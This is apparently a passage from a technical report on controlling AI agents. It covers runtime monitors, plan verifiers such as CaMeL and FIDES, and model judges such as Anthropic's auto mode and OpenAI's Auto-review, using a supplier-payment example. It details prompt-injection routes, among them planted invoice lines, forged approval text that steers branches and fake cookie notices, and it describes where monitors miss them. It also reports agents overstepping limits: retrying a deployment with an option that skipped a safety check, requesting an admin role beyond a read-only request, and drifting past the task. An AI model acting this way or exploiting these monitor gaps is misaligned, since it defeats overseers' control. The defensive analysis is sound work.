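| Each agent and day | One agent that makes many payments | Five agents that each pay $1,000 |

A company can keep several of these totals at once, since each is only a number, but more limits will interrupt more legitimate work. A supplier with a contract for five monthly instalments, for example, would reach the invoice limit in the second month, so a manager should be able to approve the whole schedule once. The engine should also take the invoice number from the finance system where it can, because if the agent supplies the wrong number, the payment counts towards the wrong total.

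### State that several agents share

MI9 keeps a separate state machine for each agent, so it would miss Joseph's case, in which five agents each contact the same customer once in a day. A counter kept for each customer would catch the second message, as long as all five agents go through an engine that can read and update the counter.

Shared counters create a timing problem. Suppose two accounts-payable agents pick up the Hallam invoice at the same moment, and each proposes to pay $1,000. The engine reads a total of $0 for the first agent, then reads $0 again for the second because it hasn't yet recorded the first payment. It allows both, and $2,000 leaves the account despite a limit of $1,000.

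The engine can prevent this by checking the total and reserving the money in one indivisible step. The first request then raises the total to $1,000 before the payment goes out, and the second request fails. If the bank rejects the first payment, the engine cancels the reservation so the agent can try again.

This is harder when the engine runs on several machines, because each may hold its own copy of the total. Kyvvu's product lets the copies differ briefly before bringing them back into agreement. Kaptein and colleagues accept that it may therefore miss violations when many agents act at once. A missed violation is probably acceptable for customer contacts, since the worst result is an extra email. For payments and information barriers, the engine should wait for the current value. The delay should be manageable, because the shared state consists of counters and tags, not full histories.

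When one agent delegates a task to another, it may need to inherit restrictions from the agent that helps it. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution with an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. The reply may contain related information from the trading side, which would leave the advisory agent holding information from both sides even though neither agent broke a rule on its own. The paper suggests that, at a minimum, the helper's highest sensitivity level and any barrier tags should pass back to the agent that asked. It does not settle which agent's record should include a violation by the helper.

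Spending limits also need a rule for delegation. Without one, an agent with $1,000 left could give two helpers permission to spend $1,000 each. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes conservation laws that govern how the resource budgets of delegated agents relate to the original budget.

The company also has to decide who may read the shared state and the logs behind it, because they can contain the confidential information that the rules protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors broad access to the decisions and scores, but letting only people investigating an incident open the contents of each step.

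Even a bare tag can reveal information. If the state bars the trading agent from dealing in one company's shares, anyone who reads that entry can guess that the advisory side knows something about the company. The engine's refusals carry the same risk because the agent receives the reason as input. The message "Blocked by an information barrier" reveals less than one that names the deal.

### Duties that a monitor cannot enforce

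Even an engine with a complete and current record of the past can't enforce every policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it.

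One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first it allows everything, and when the program reads a file it moves to the second, where it blocks all messages. The Chinese Wall and the running total work the same way with more states.

Safety properties can still be poor policies. This ban would stop the accounts-payable agent from leaking Hallam's bank details, but it would also stop the agent from emailing Hallam about the payment, because the agent has to read the invoice first. The company could narrow the ban to addresses that aren't in the supplier record. Schneider also warns that the monitor has to recognise every way of sending a message, and some may be hard to find.

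Now suppose the company also requires the agent to send the supplier a confirmation email after paying an invoice. However long the agent delays, it might still send the email at the next step, so the monitor can never determine that it has broken the rule. The monitor could refuse every other action until the agent sends the confirmation. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller who has taken a customer's money, and notes that the seller can simply stop. An agent can also stop, and a monitor that can only halt it can't make it send the confirmation.

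A deadline doesn't solve the problem. If the agent must send the confirmation within an hour, the violation occurs at a definite time, but the monitor can't prevent it. It can only raise an alarm when the hour is up, as AgenticRei does with its obligations.

Ray applies this limit to agents whose actions can't be undone, using almost the same example, a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it were able to hold the payment until the agent had written the confirmation, and then release both. If it has to allow or refuse each action immediately, it can't enforce the rule, because it would either let through a payment that the agent never confirms or block one that the agent was about to confirm. For Hallam, the simplest solution is to have ordinary code, rather than the agent, send the confirmation when the bank accepts the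 payment.

Violations of other policies can't be detected from any single run. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user asks a scheduling assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it share when she is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so each offer looks fine on its own. The interview's influence is visible only when the two runs are compared.

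Schneider had already excluded information-flow policies from those his monitors could enforce exactly, for the same reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations. They also asked nine language models to judge such runs one action at a time. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three trials, compared with one trial of a harmless control. When they showed the models both runs together, eight identified the violation in every trial, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30.

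Real agents may seldom leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 test runs, which puts its leak rate on that task below about 4% with 95% confidence. A company that wants more assurance can compare offline runs that differ only in the sensitive fact, or it can accept a monitor that raises false alarms. It can also give the agent a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy", so that the agent never receives the sensitive fact.

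## Fixing or checking the plan before it is carried out

A monitor that checks one action at a time can't make the agent send Hallam a confirmation after paying. If the company can see the whole plan before the agent starts, it can reject any plan that includes the payment without a confirmation after it. But someone has to write the plan before the agent opens the invoice, and the right plan may depend on what the invoice contains.

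In the article with the five test cases, Forrester also describes what vendors are building. Some vendors have people write the plan, some have their own platform write it, and others let the agent write it and then check it. Researchers have developed another design, in which a language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a program.

### A process model written by people

A process model is a flowchart that people draw and software executes. For supplier payments, the steps might be to match the invoice to a supplier record, wait for a manager's approval if the amount is above $1,000, pay, and send a confirmation. The agent handles only the steps that need judgement, such as reading the invoice PDF. Approval steps, time limits and escalations are part of the flowchart, so the agent can't decide to skip them.

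The invoice-number check that blocks Joseph's split payment is an example of this design. According to Forrester, the software accepts only one payment process per invoice number, however many the agent tries to start. It can do this without understanding the agent's plan.

The company gives up flexibility because people set the constraints when they design the flowchart. If Hallam sends a credit note and nobody drew a path for credit notes, the agent can't invent one, and an employee has to take over. This is probably a good trade for routine invoices, since the company already knows the right steps and repeats them hundreds of times. But the flowchart protects against a changed account number only if it includes a step that compares the number with the supplier record.

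### A platform that plans and hands out single steps

In the second design, the platform's own agents write a plan for each request, check it against policy and get any required approvals. The platform then gives the working agent one approved step at a time. This could suit a company that buys an agent from a vendor and can't see how it plans.

*PlanTwin* (2026) describes a similar division of work, meant to protect private data. A model in the cloud writes the plan, and a gatekeeper on the company's side checks every step before running it on the real data. The gatekeeper rejects operations that aren't on the allowed list for that type of object, enforces a budget for each object, and refers ambiguous or high-risk steps to a person.

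Forrester objects that the company has removed the ability it bought the agent for. An agent that can't plan is "a glorified function call", and the design fails on tasks where the agent is valuable because it can find steps that nobody scripted. The platform's planner can also make the same mistakes the working agent would have made. If two bills could be "the Hallam invoice" and the planner picks the wrong one, it will hand out a series of approved steps to pay that bill.

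### A plan that the agent writes and software checks

The agent can instead write its own plan and submit it for review. The checker looks at the whole plan or only its riskiest steps, then blocks the plan, sends it to a person, or narrows what the agent may do.

A plan has to name the tools, the source of each argument and the condition for each branch before it can be checked properly. A checker can do little with "Review the invoice and pay it if everything looks right." *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that every step declare its inputs, outputs and expected side effects, and that the software keep numbered versions of the plan. It also separates the plan from permission to carry it out, and keeps separate records of what the agent planned and what it did. Forrester considers it difficult to convert agents' varied plans into a standard form, but sees this design as the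 most likely to become a common standard, because companies could place tighter restrictions on agents that don't expose their plans.

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan in a small programming language. The plan specifies stages, the tool call at each stage, and the conditions for moving to the next. In their example, an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only after a check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if there are 24 or fewer, but it omits the check for flights already taken.

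A program called a verifier finds the omission before the agent calls any tool. It tracks what must be true of each value at each stage of the plan, then checks whether every tool call will receive valid arguments, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible route through the plan obeys every policy rule. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and can try again, up to eight times.

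This solves part of the confirmation problem. The verifier can reject a plan if any branch makes a payment and then finishes without a confirmation. Under a similar rule tested by He and colleagues, an agent that writes a file must later read it back. The verifier still can't guarantee that the agent will reach the last step, because the mail server may fail or the agent may depart from the plan.

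For that reason, Soteria also checks each tool call at run time. It recorded no violations in tests on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best other system. Most of the protection came from the run-time check. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, checking the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the run-time check brought them to zero. The plan seems to help mainly by giving the agent a next step when the run-time check blocks a call.

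The count of zero violations covers only the rules that Soteria enforces, and He and colleagues corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The count shows that the enforcement works, but it would not reveal a rule that misstates the airline's policy. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks.

Soteria also lowered Opus 4.6's completion rate on 43 longer, harder tasks involving files, documents and command lines, from 30.2% without a guard to 18.6%. Without a guard, however, the agent completed only 11.6% of the tasks without a violation. Airline tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much with Soteria as without a guard, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The long tasks needed only one plan each and cost less with Soteria than without a guard.

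When the agent could assemble its plan from procedures that the verifier had already approved, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write the whole plan itself. A company could have a "pay a supplier" procedure approved in advance and let the agent decide when to use it, which would restore some of the predictability of a process model.

### CaMeL: a program written from the request alone

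A checker that reviews the agent's plan may not have access to what the agent had read when it wrote the plan. If the agent opened Hallam's PDF before planning, the attacker's planted line may have influenced the plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids this by writing the plan before any untrusted text arrives. The model can write any program but can't revise it after reading the invoice, so it is hard to say how much freedom this leaves the agent.

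The design builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the design divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The quarantined model reads emails and documents, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

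For "Pay the Hallam invoice", the privileged model might write this:

```
email   = find_latest_email("Hallam invoice")
details = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount", email.pdf)
submit_payment("Hallam", details.account, details.amount)
```

In the second line of the program, the quarantined model reads the PDF, including the planted request to email Hallam's bank details to the attacker. The request fails because the model has no email tool and the program contains no call that sends email.

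Fixing the plan does not protect against the changed account number. The program pays whatever account the quarantined model finds on the invoice, so if a fraudster put the number there, the fraudster receives $5,000. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a fixed plan prevents planted text from adding a tool call, but not from changing the inputs to calls already in the plan. Willison's original proposal had this weakness too.

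CaMeL addresses this by tracking provenance, meaning where each value came from. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and carries the tags over to anything derived from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments and their tags against a policy. The company could require the account number in `submit_payment` to come from a trusted source. The interpreter would then trace `details.account` to an email from outside the company and block the payment or ask the employee.

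That rule would also block an honest invoice, because the tag records where the number came from, not whether it is correct. The program should take the number from the company's own records instead:

```
supplier = get_supplier_record("Hallam")
submit_payment("Hallam", supplier.account, details.amount)
```

Now a changed account number on the invoice has no effect. But the amount still comes from the invoice, so a forged bill for $50,000 would pass a rule that covers only the account. The company could take the amount from the purchase order or have a manager confirm it. It also needs to control who can edit supplier records. If another agent had already copied the new account number from an email into Hallam's record, it would appear to come from a trusted source unless the record had kept the number's tag.

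Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. A side benefit is privacy, since the privileged model receives only the request and the company that runs it never gets the contents of the invoices.

### FIDES: labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

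When the software combines two pieces of data, the result's label keeps the restrictions of both. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read the first document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the second, only Ben and Carla may read the summary.

Two basic rules use these labels. The first allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it or its arguments. A company can relax this for particular arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address. The second allows the agent to send information only to people allowed to read it. This would stop the leak of Hallam's bank details, because the attacker isn't on the list of readers.

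If the model read every invoice directly, its conversation would become untrusted and it could no longer make payments. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or query an isolated model about them. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

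The isolated model can be limited to yes-or-no answers. These carry very little of an attacker's text, so a policy may allow the planner to act on them. For Hallam, the planner could ask whether the two PDFs have different invoice numbers and, if so, ask the employee which bill to pay. Costa and colleagues didn't test these restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them, so their results don't show how well the restriction works.

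### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues used to test Progent, is the usual test for these systems. It contains 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), combined these tasks with attacks to make 629 security test cases.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

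| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks on, none succeeded against FIDES, excluding three that AgentDojo counted as successes but the researchers judged harmless. The researchers also report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. But average task completion across the four environments fell sharply, from about 84% for the undefended agent to 50%.

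A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables. Some of the loss will remain because FIDES blocks certain tasks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill using the details printed on it, and reading the file makes the conversation untrusted.

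The perfect security result also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to decide whether to trust, say, the notes in a supplier record.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL again with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, and many failures came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, so the result doesn't show how much CaMeL lowered the completion rate. But in banking, CaMeL and their own system both blocked 6 of the 16 tasks for security reasons, even though there were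 no attacks.

### Checking CaMeL's program in advance

CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches each tool call. If the last step breaks a rule, the company has already paid to run the earlier ones. CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of every route it could take and checks that map against the rules before anything runs. One of its sample rules bars `send_money` whenever the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A similar rule for `submit_payment` would reject the first Hallam program before the agent searched the mailbox. The privileged model would receive the route that breaks the rule and could rewrite the program.

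CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs, so CaMeL's run-time checks are still necessary. But CaMeLoT can enforce rules about the whole plan, such as requiring the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. In a test about responding to security alerts, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote those plans themselves and chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often real plans go wrong in these ways.

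### Attacks that choose the branch

Other papers from 2026 dispute how much the guarantees cover. The main problem is that untrusted text can affect an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose the program takes Hallam's account number from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order. It then asks the quarantined model, "Does this invoice show a manager's approval?" and pays if the answer is yes. An attacker who types "Approved by the finance manager" on the invoice can trigger the payment, even though both arguments come from trusted sources.

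*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds in a formal analysis that tags don't protect every plan if they follow data but ignore branches. The paper doesn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to close this gap by tagging whatever depends on a branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that a branch the program doesn't take can also reveal information, because CaMeL never adds the tag in that case. The paper accepts that a one-bit leak would be unremarkable by itself, but concludes more broadly that neither CaMeL nor FIDES has a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. Costa and colleagues claim only that FIDES controls direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from their order.

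*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake one inside an advertisement. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website without departing from its plan. Rules about arguments help less here, because the screen position of a click can't be judged without knowing what is there.

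For the Hallam payment, the remedy is simpler. Like a checkpoint, the program should take the approval from the company's approval system.

### Plans that must change midway

Sometimes the agent can't know the right steps until it has started. The Hallam program retrieves the latest matching email, so it would pay the newer bill without detecting that there are two, whereas an ordinary agent might notice the second bill and ask about it.

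Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They quote one of the other 91, "Pay the bill bill-december-2023.txt", where the agent can predict from the request that it will read a file and then send money. Their 60 new tasks all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first.

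CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models tested, while GPT-4o with no defense completed 53%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but an agent that completes no tasks gives attackers few opportunities. Progent, which adjusts permissions during a task, completed only 7% with GPT-4o because it struggled to assign the right permissions among so many tools. DRIFT, which starts with a plan and checks departures from it as they arise, completed 30% and let fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

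These tasks are an extreme case, since Li and colleagues chose each one so that a fixed plan would fail. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out an obvious way to handle a surprise. A company's results would depend on how many of its invoices are routine.

One solution is to write the alternatives into the plan from the start. The Hallam program could count the matching emails and ask the employee if there is more than one. Foerster and colleagues write far more alternatives into their plans for computer tasks, which average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never runs. Even so, the system retains at most 57% of the performance of leading models that can look at the screen before each action. The planner has to foresee every surprise, and each added branch is another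 route an attacker might steer the agent into.

The agent can also stop and write a new plan. The new plan needs its own check, since approval of the old one doesn't cover steps that weren't in it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* provides for another policy check when a plan changes after authorisation. If the new plan draws on what the agent has read, it also loses the protection of coming only from the user's request. It is safer for Hallam to ask the employee which bill to pay and write a new program from the answer.

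*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner, Prudentia, that is given the labels and rules in advance so it can avoid steps that the checks would block. When it can't avoid using untrusted data, it can ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each call. An employee who has confirmed the new account number with Hallam by phone could endorse it once, and the agent could then use it for the rest of the task. The paper recommends approving individual calls that would disclose private information, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who will receive the information and why.

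## Language models that judge each proposed action

A coded rule can check the amount and the account number of the Hallam payment, but not whether the payment is what the employee meant by "Pay the Hallam invoice." A second language model, acting as a judge, can try to check that by comparing the instruction with the proposed call. Nobody has to foresee the situation and write a rule for it. But the judge, like the agent, is a language model and can misread the instruction.

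Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer products with a model judge. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates, but these come from coding agents, so they are only a rough guide to how accurately a judge would assess supplier payments.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a model judge answers most of these requests instead. Anthropic describes a sequence that starts with the cheapest checks:

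1. Ordinary rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then never reach the judge.
2. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, since the user can review them later.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The judge first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
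4. If the filter flags an action, the judge examines the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides.

The fixed part of the judge's prompt explains how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. A company can edit the rest, which lists the systems it trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions. The default prompt has more than twenty blocking rules for actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside the company, turning off logging and changing shared systems.

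The fixed part defines consent strictly. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Auto mode would block the second attempt in one of Anthropic's logged incidents, where a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a user who asked for read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the judge blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. This case would be hard to cover with a coded rule, which couldn't simply ban the role because some users legitimately need it.

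When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

### What the judge can and can't see

Anthropic gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of those calls. In the Hallam case, the judge would receive the employee's instruction and the agent's calls to search the mailbox, open a PDF and make the proposed payment.

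This defends well against the planted line in the PDF. The judge never reads that line, and an email that sends a supplier's bank details to an unfamiliar address looks wrong whatever prompted it. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

The judge is a poor defence against the changed account number because it can see which account the agent wants to pay but has neither the invoice nor the supplier record to compare it with. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation. If the user never named a particular job on the computing cluster, its judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

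### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

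The second look eliminated about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

The 17% is about nine actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed, and the judge may be worse at catching those.

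In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed its benefits.

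A model that judges payments could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the employee types, "Sort out Hallam, they're chasing us," and the agent proposes to pay both bills. The message is clearly about money owed to Hallam, so the judge could mistake it for consent to both payments. But the employee never said that both bills were due, and may not know that there are two.

### When almost every call is harmless

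Even with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, most of the calls a judge blocks can be harmless, because harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous. The judge blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, which is about 40. At a 17% miss rate, it also blocks about 8 of the dangerous calls and lets 2 through. About one in six of the blocked calls is therefore dangerous.

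That proportion depends heavily on how many calls are dangerous, which is an assumption here:

| Dangerous calls per 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls caught | Dangerous calls missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

If a company's agents made 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them dangerous, auto mode would let through about two dangerous calls and block about 40 harmless ones. The false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after each. The missed calls are a bigger concern. With the fast filter alone, the company would miss fewer than one dangerous call a day but block about 850 harmless ones.

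Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise let the agent run without checks. It does not consider the judge a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and a finance department could reasonably require the same review for large payments.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox and asks the user for approval before acting outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review, leaving 720 that would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped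 to ask the user after the other 3.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation receives more than Anthropic's judge does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. A reviewer that received the Hallam invoice and the supplier record could detect that the account numbers differ, but it could also read the attacker's planted line.

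In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to block.

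Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better. OpenAI tested invented cases, while Anthropic tested real actions from its staff's sessions, which may be harder to recognise as overeager. The judge models have also changed since auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking in April.

Auto-review also evaluates only actions that would otherwise need approval. If the company's settings let the agent submit payments without approval, the reviewer never evaluates the Hallam payment.

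### Outside tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from two outside testers. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the judge. Apollo then tested the judge again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

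Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the results on the unseen set are more informative. On the unseen set, the new judge caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old judge had also missed 12% of the unseen set, the new one would have missed about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

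Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), confirms the exercise but gives no miss rates. Apollo sells monitoring software and hopes to run more such tests for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the work going well. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do unprompted, and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

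Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The results without any judge change how this comparison looks:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a judge | Attacks that succeeded with a judge |
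|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode's judge adds. There is stronger evidence for Auto-review, which cut successful attacks by about 70%.

Although none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

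Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, which it built itself, so the test left out any protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an average of 3.77% of indirect injection attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a different set of attacks, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts the 5.83%.

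In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He notes that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. He also doubts that it could detect harmful code in a third-party software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a researcher's successful attack on auto mode, in which the judge sometimes blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the damage.

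### Google's semantic governance policies

Auto mode and Auto-review come with rules written for coding. Google's semantic governance policies let a company write its own rules for any tool its agents use. The feature was in preview in November 2026, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026).

In Google's system, a legal or finance team writes a rule in ordinary English, such as a ban on refunds above $75. According to Google Cloud, a language model interprets the rule again for every call. Amazon's AgentCore instead translates such rules into code.

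A gateway intercepts the agent model's response and sends any proposed tool call to the judge, along with the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools and the rules. The judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and obeys the rules. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message before the response reaches the agent.

Google's demonstration uses a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that quarterly results can go only to company addresses until the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then opens a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. No rule covers deletions, but the judge blocks this one because the user didn't ask for it.

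Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry run mode that, like AgentCore's, logs verdicts without enforcing them. Google's guides give no error rates, so a dry run is a company's main way to learn how often the judge is wrong on the company's work.

Google states several limits. The judge may give different verdicts on the same call at different times. It doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. It also has no access to facts outside the conversation, the agent's instructions or the rules, so someone has to supply the date of the earnings release.

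Google Cloud's advice on writing rules includes an example that shows why the last of these limits is dangerous. A rule requires a manager's approval for a marketing campaign. The user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval, though nobody has checked with the vice-president. An employee could release the Hallam payment the same way, by typing that a manager had agreed.

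Like AWS, Google recommends exact limits rather than words such as "reasonable". But if a company can state an exact limit, it can usually enforce that limit in code. A model judge is more useful for comparing a tool call with the user's request and for applying rules that depend on meaning, such as a rule against discussing unreleased results in email.

### Drift over a session

An agent can drift from the user's request through steps that each look acceptable and follow from the one before. Suppose an employee asks the accounts-payable agent only to pay the Hallam invoice. Just before paying it, the agent notices an older unpaid balance. It opens the supplier record to investigate, corrects what looks like an error in the payment terms, and proposes to settle the balance.

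A judge can detect this if it compares the proposed payment with the original request instead of with the previous step. Auto mode's judge receives all the user's messages, so it can make this comparison unless the harness drops or summarises the first message in a long session.

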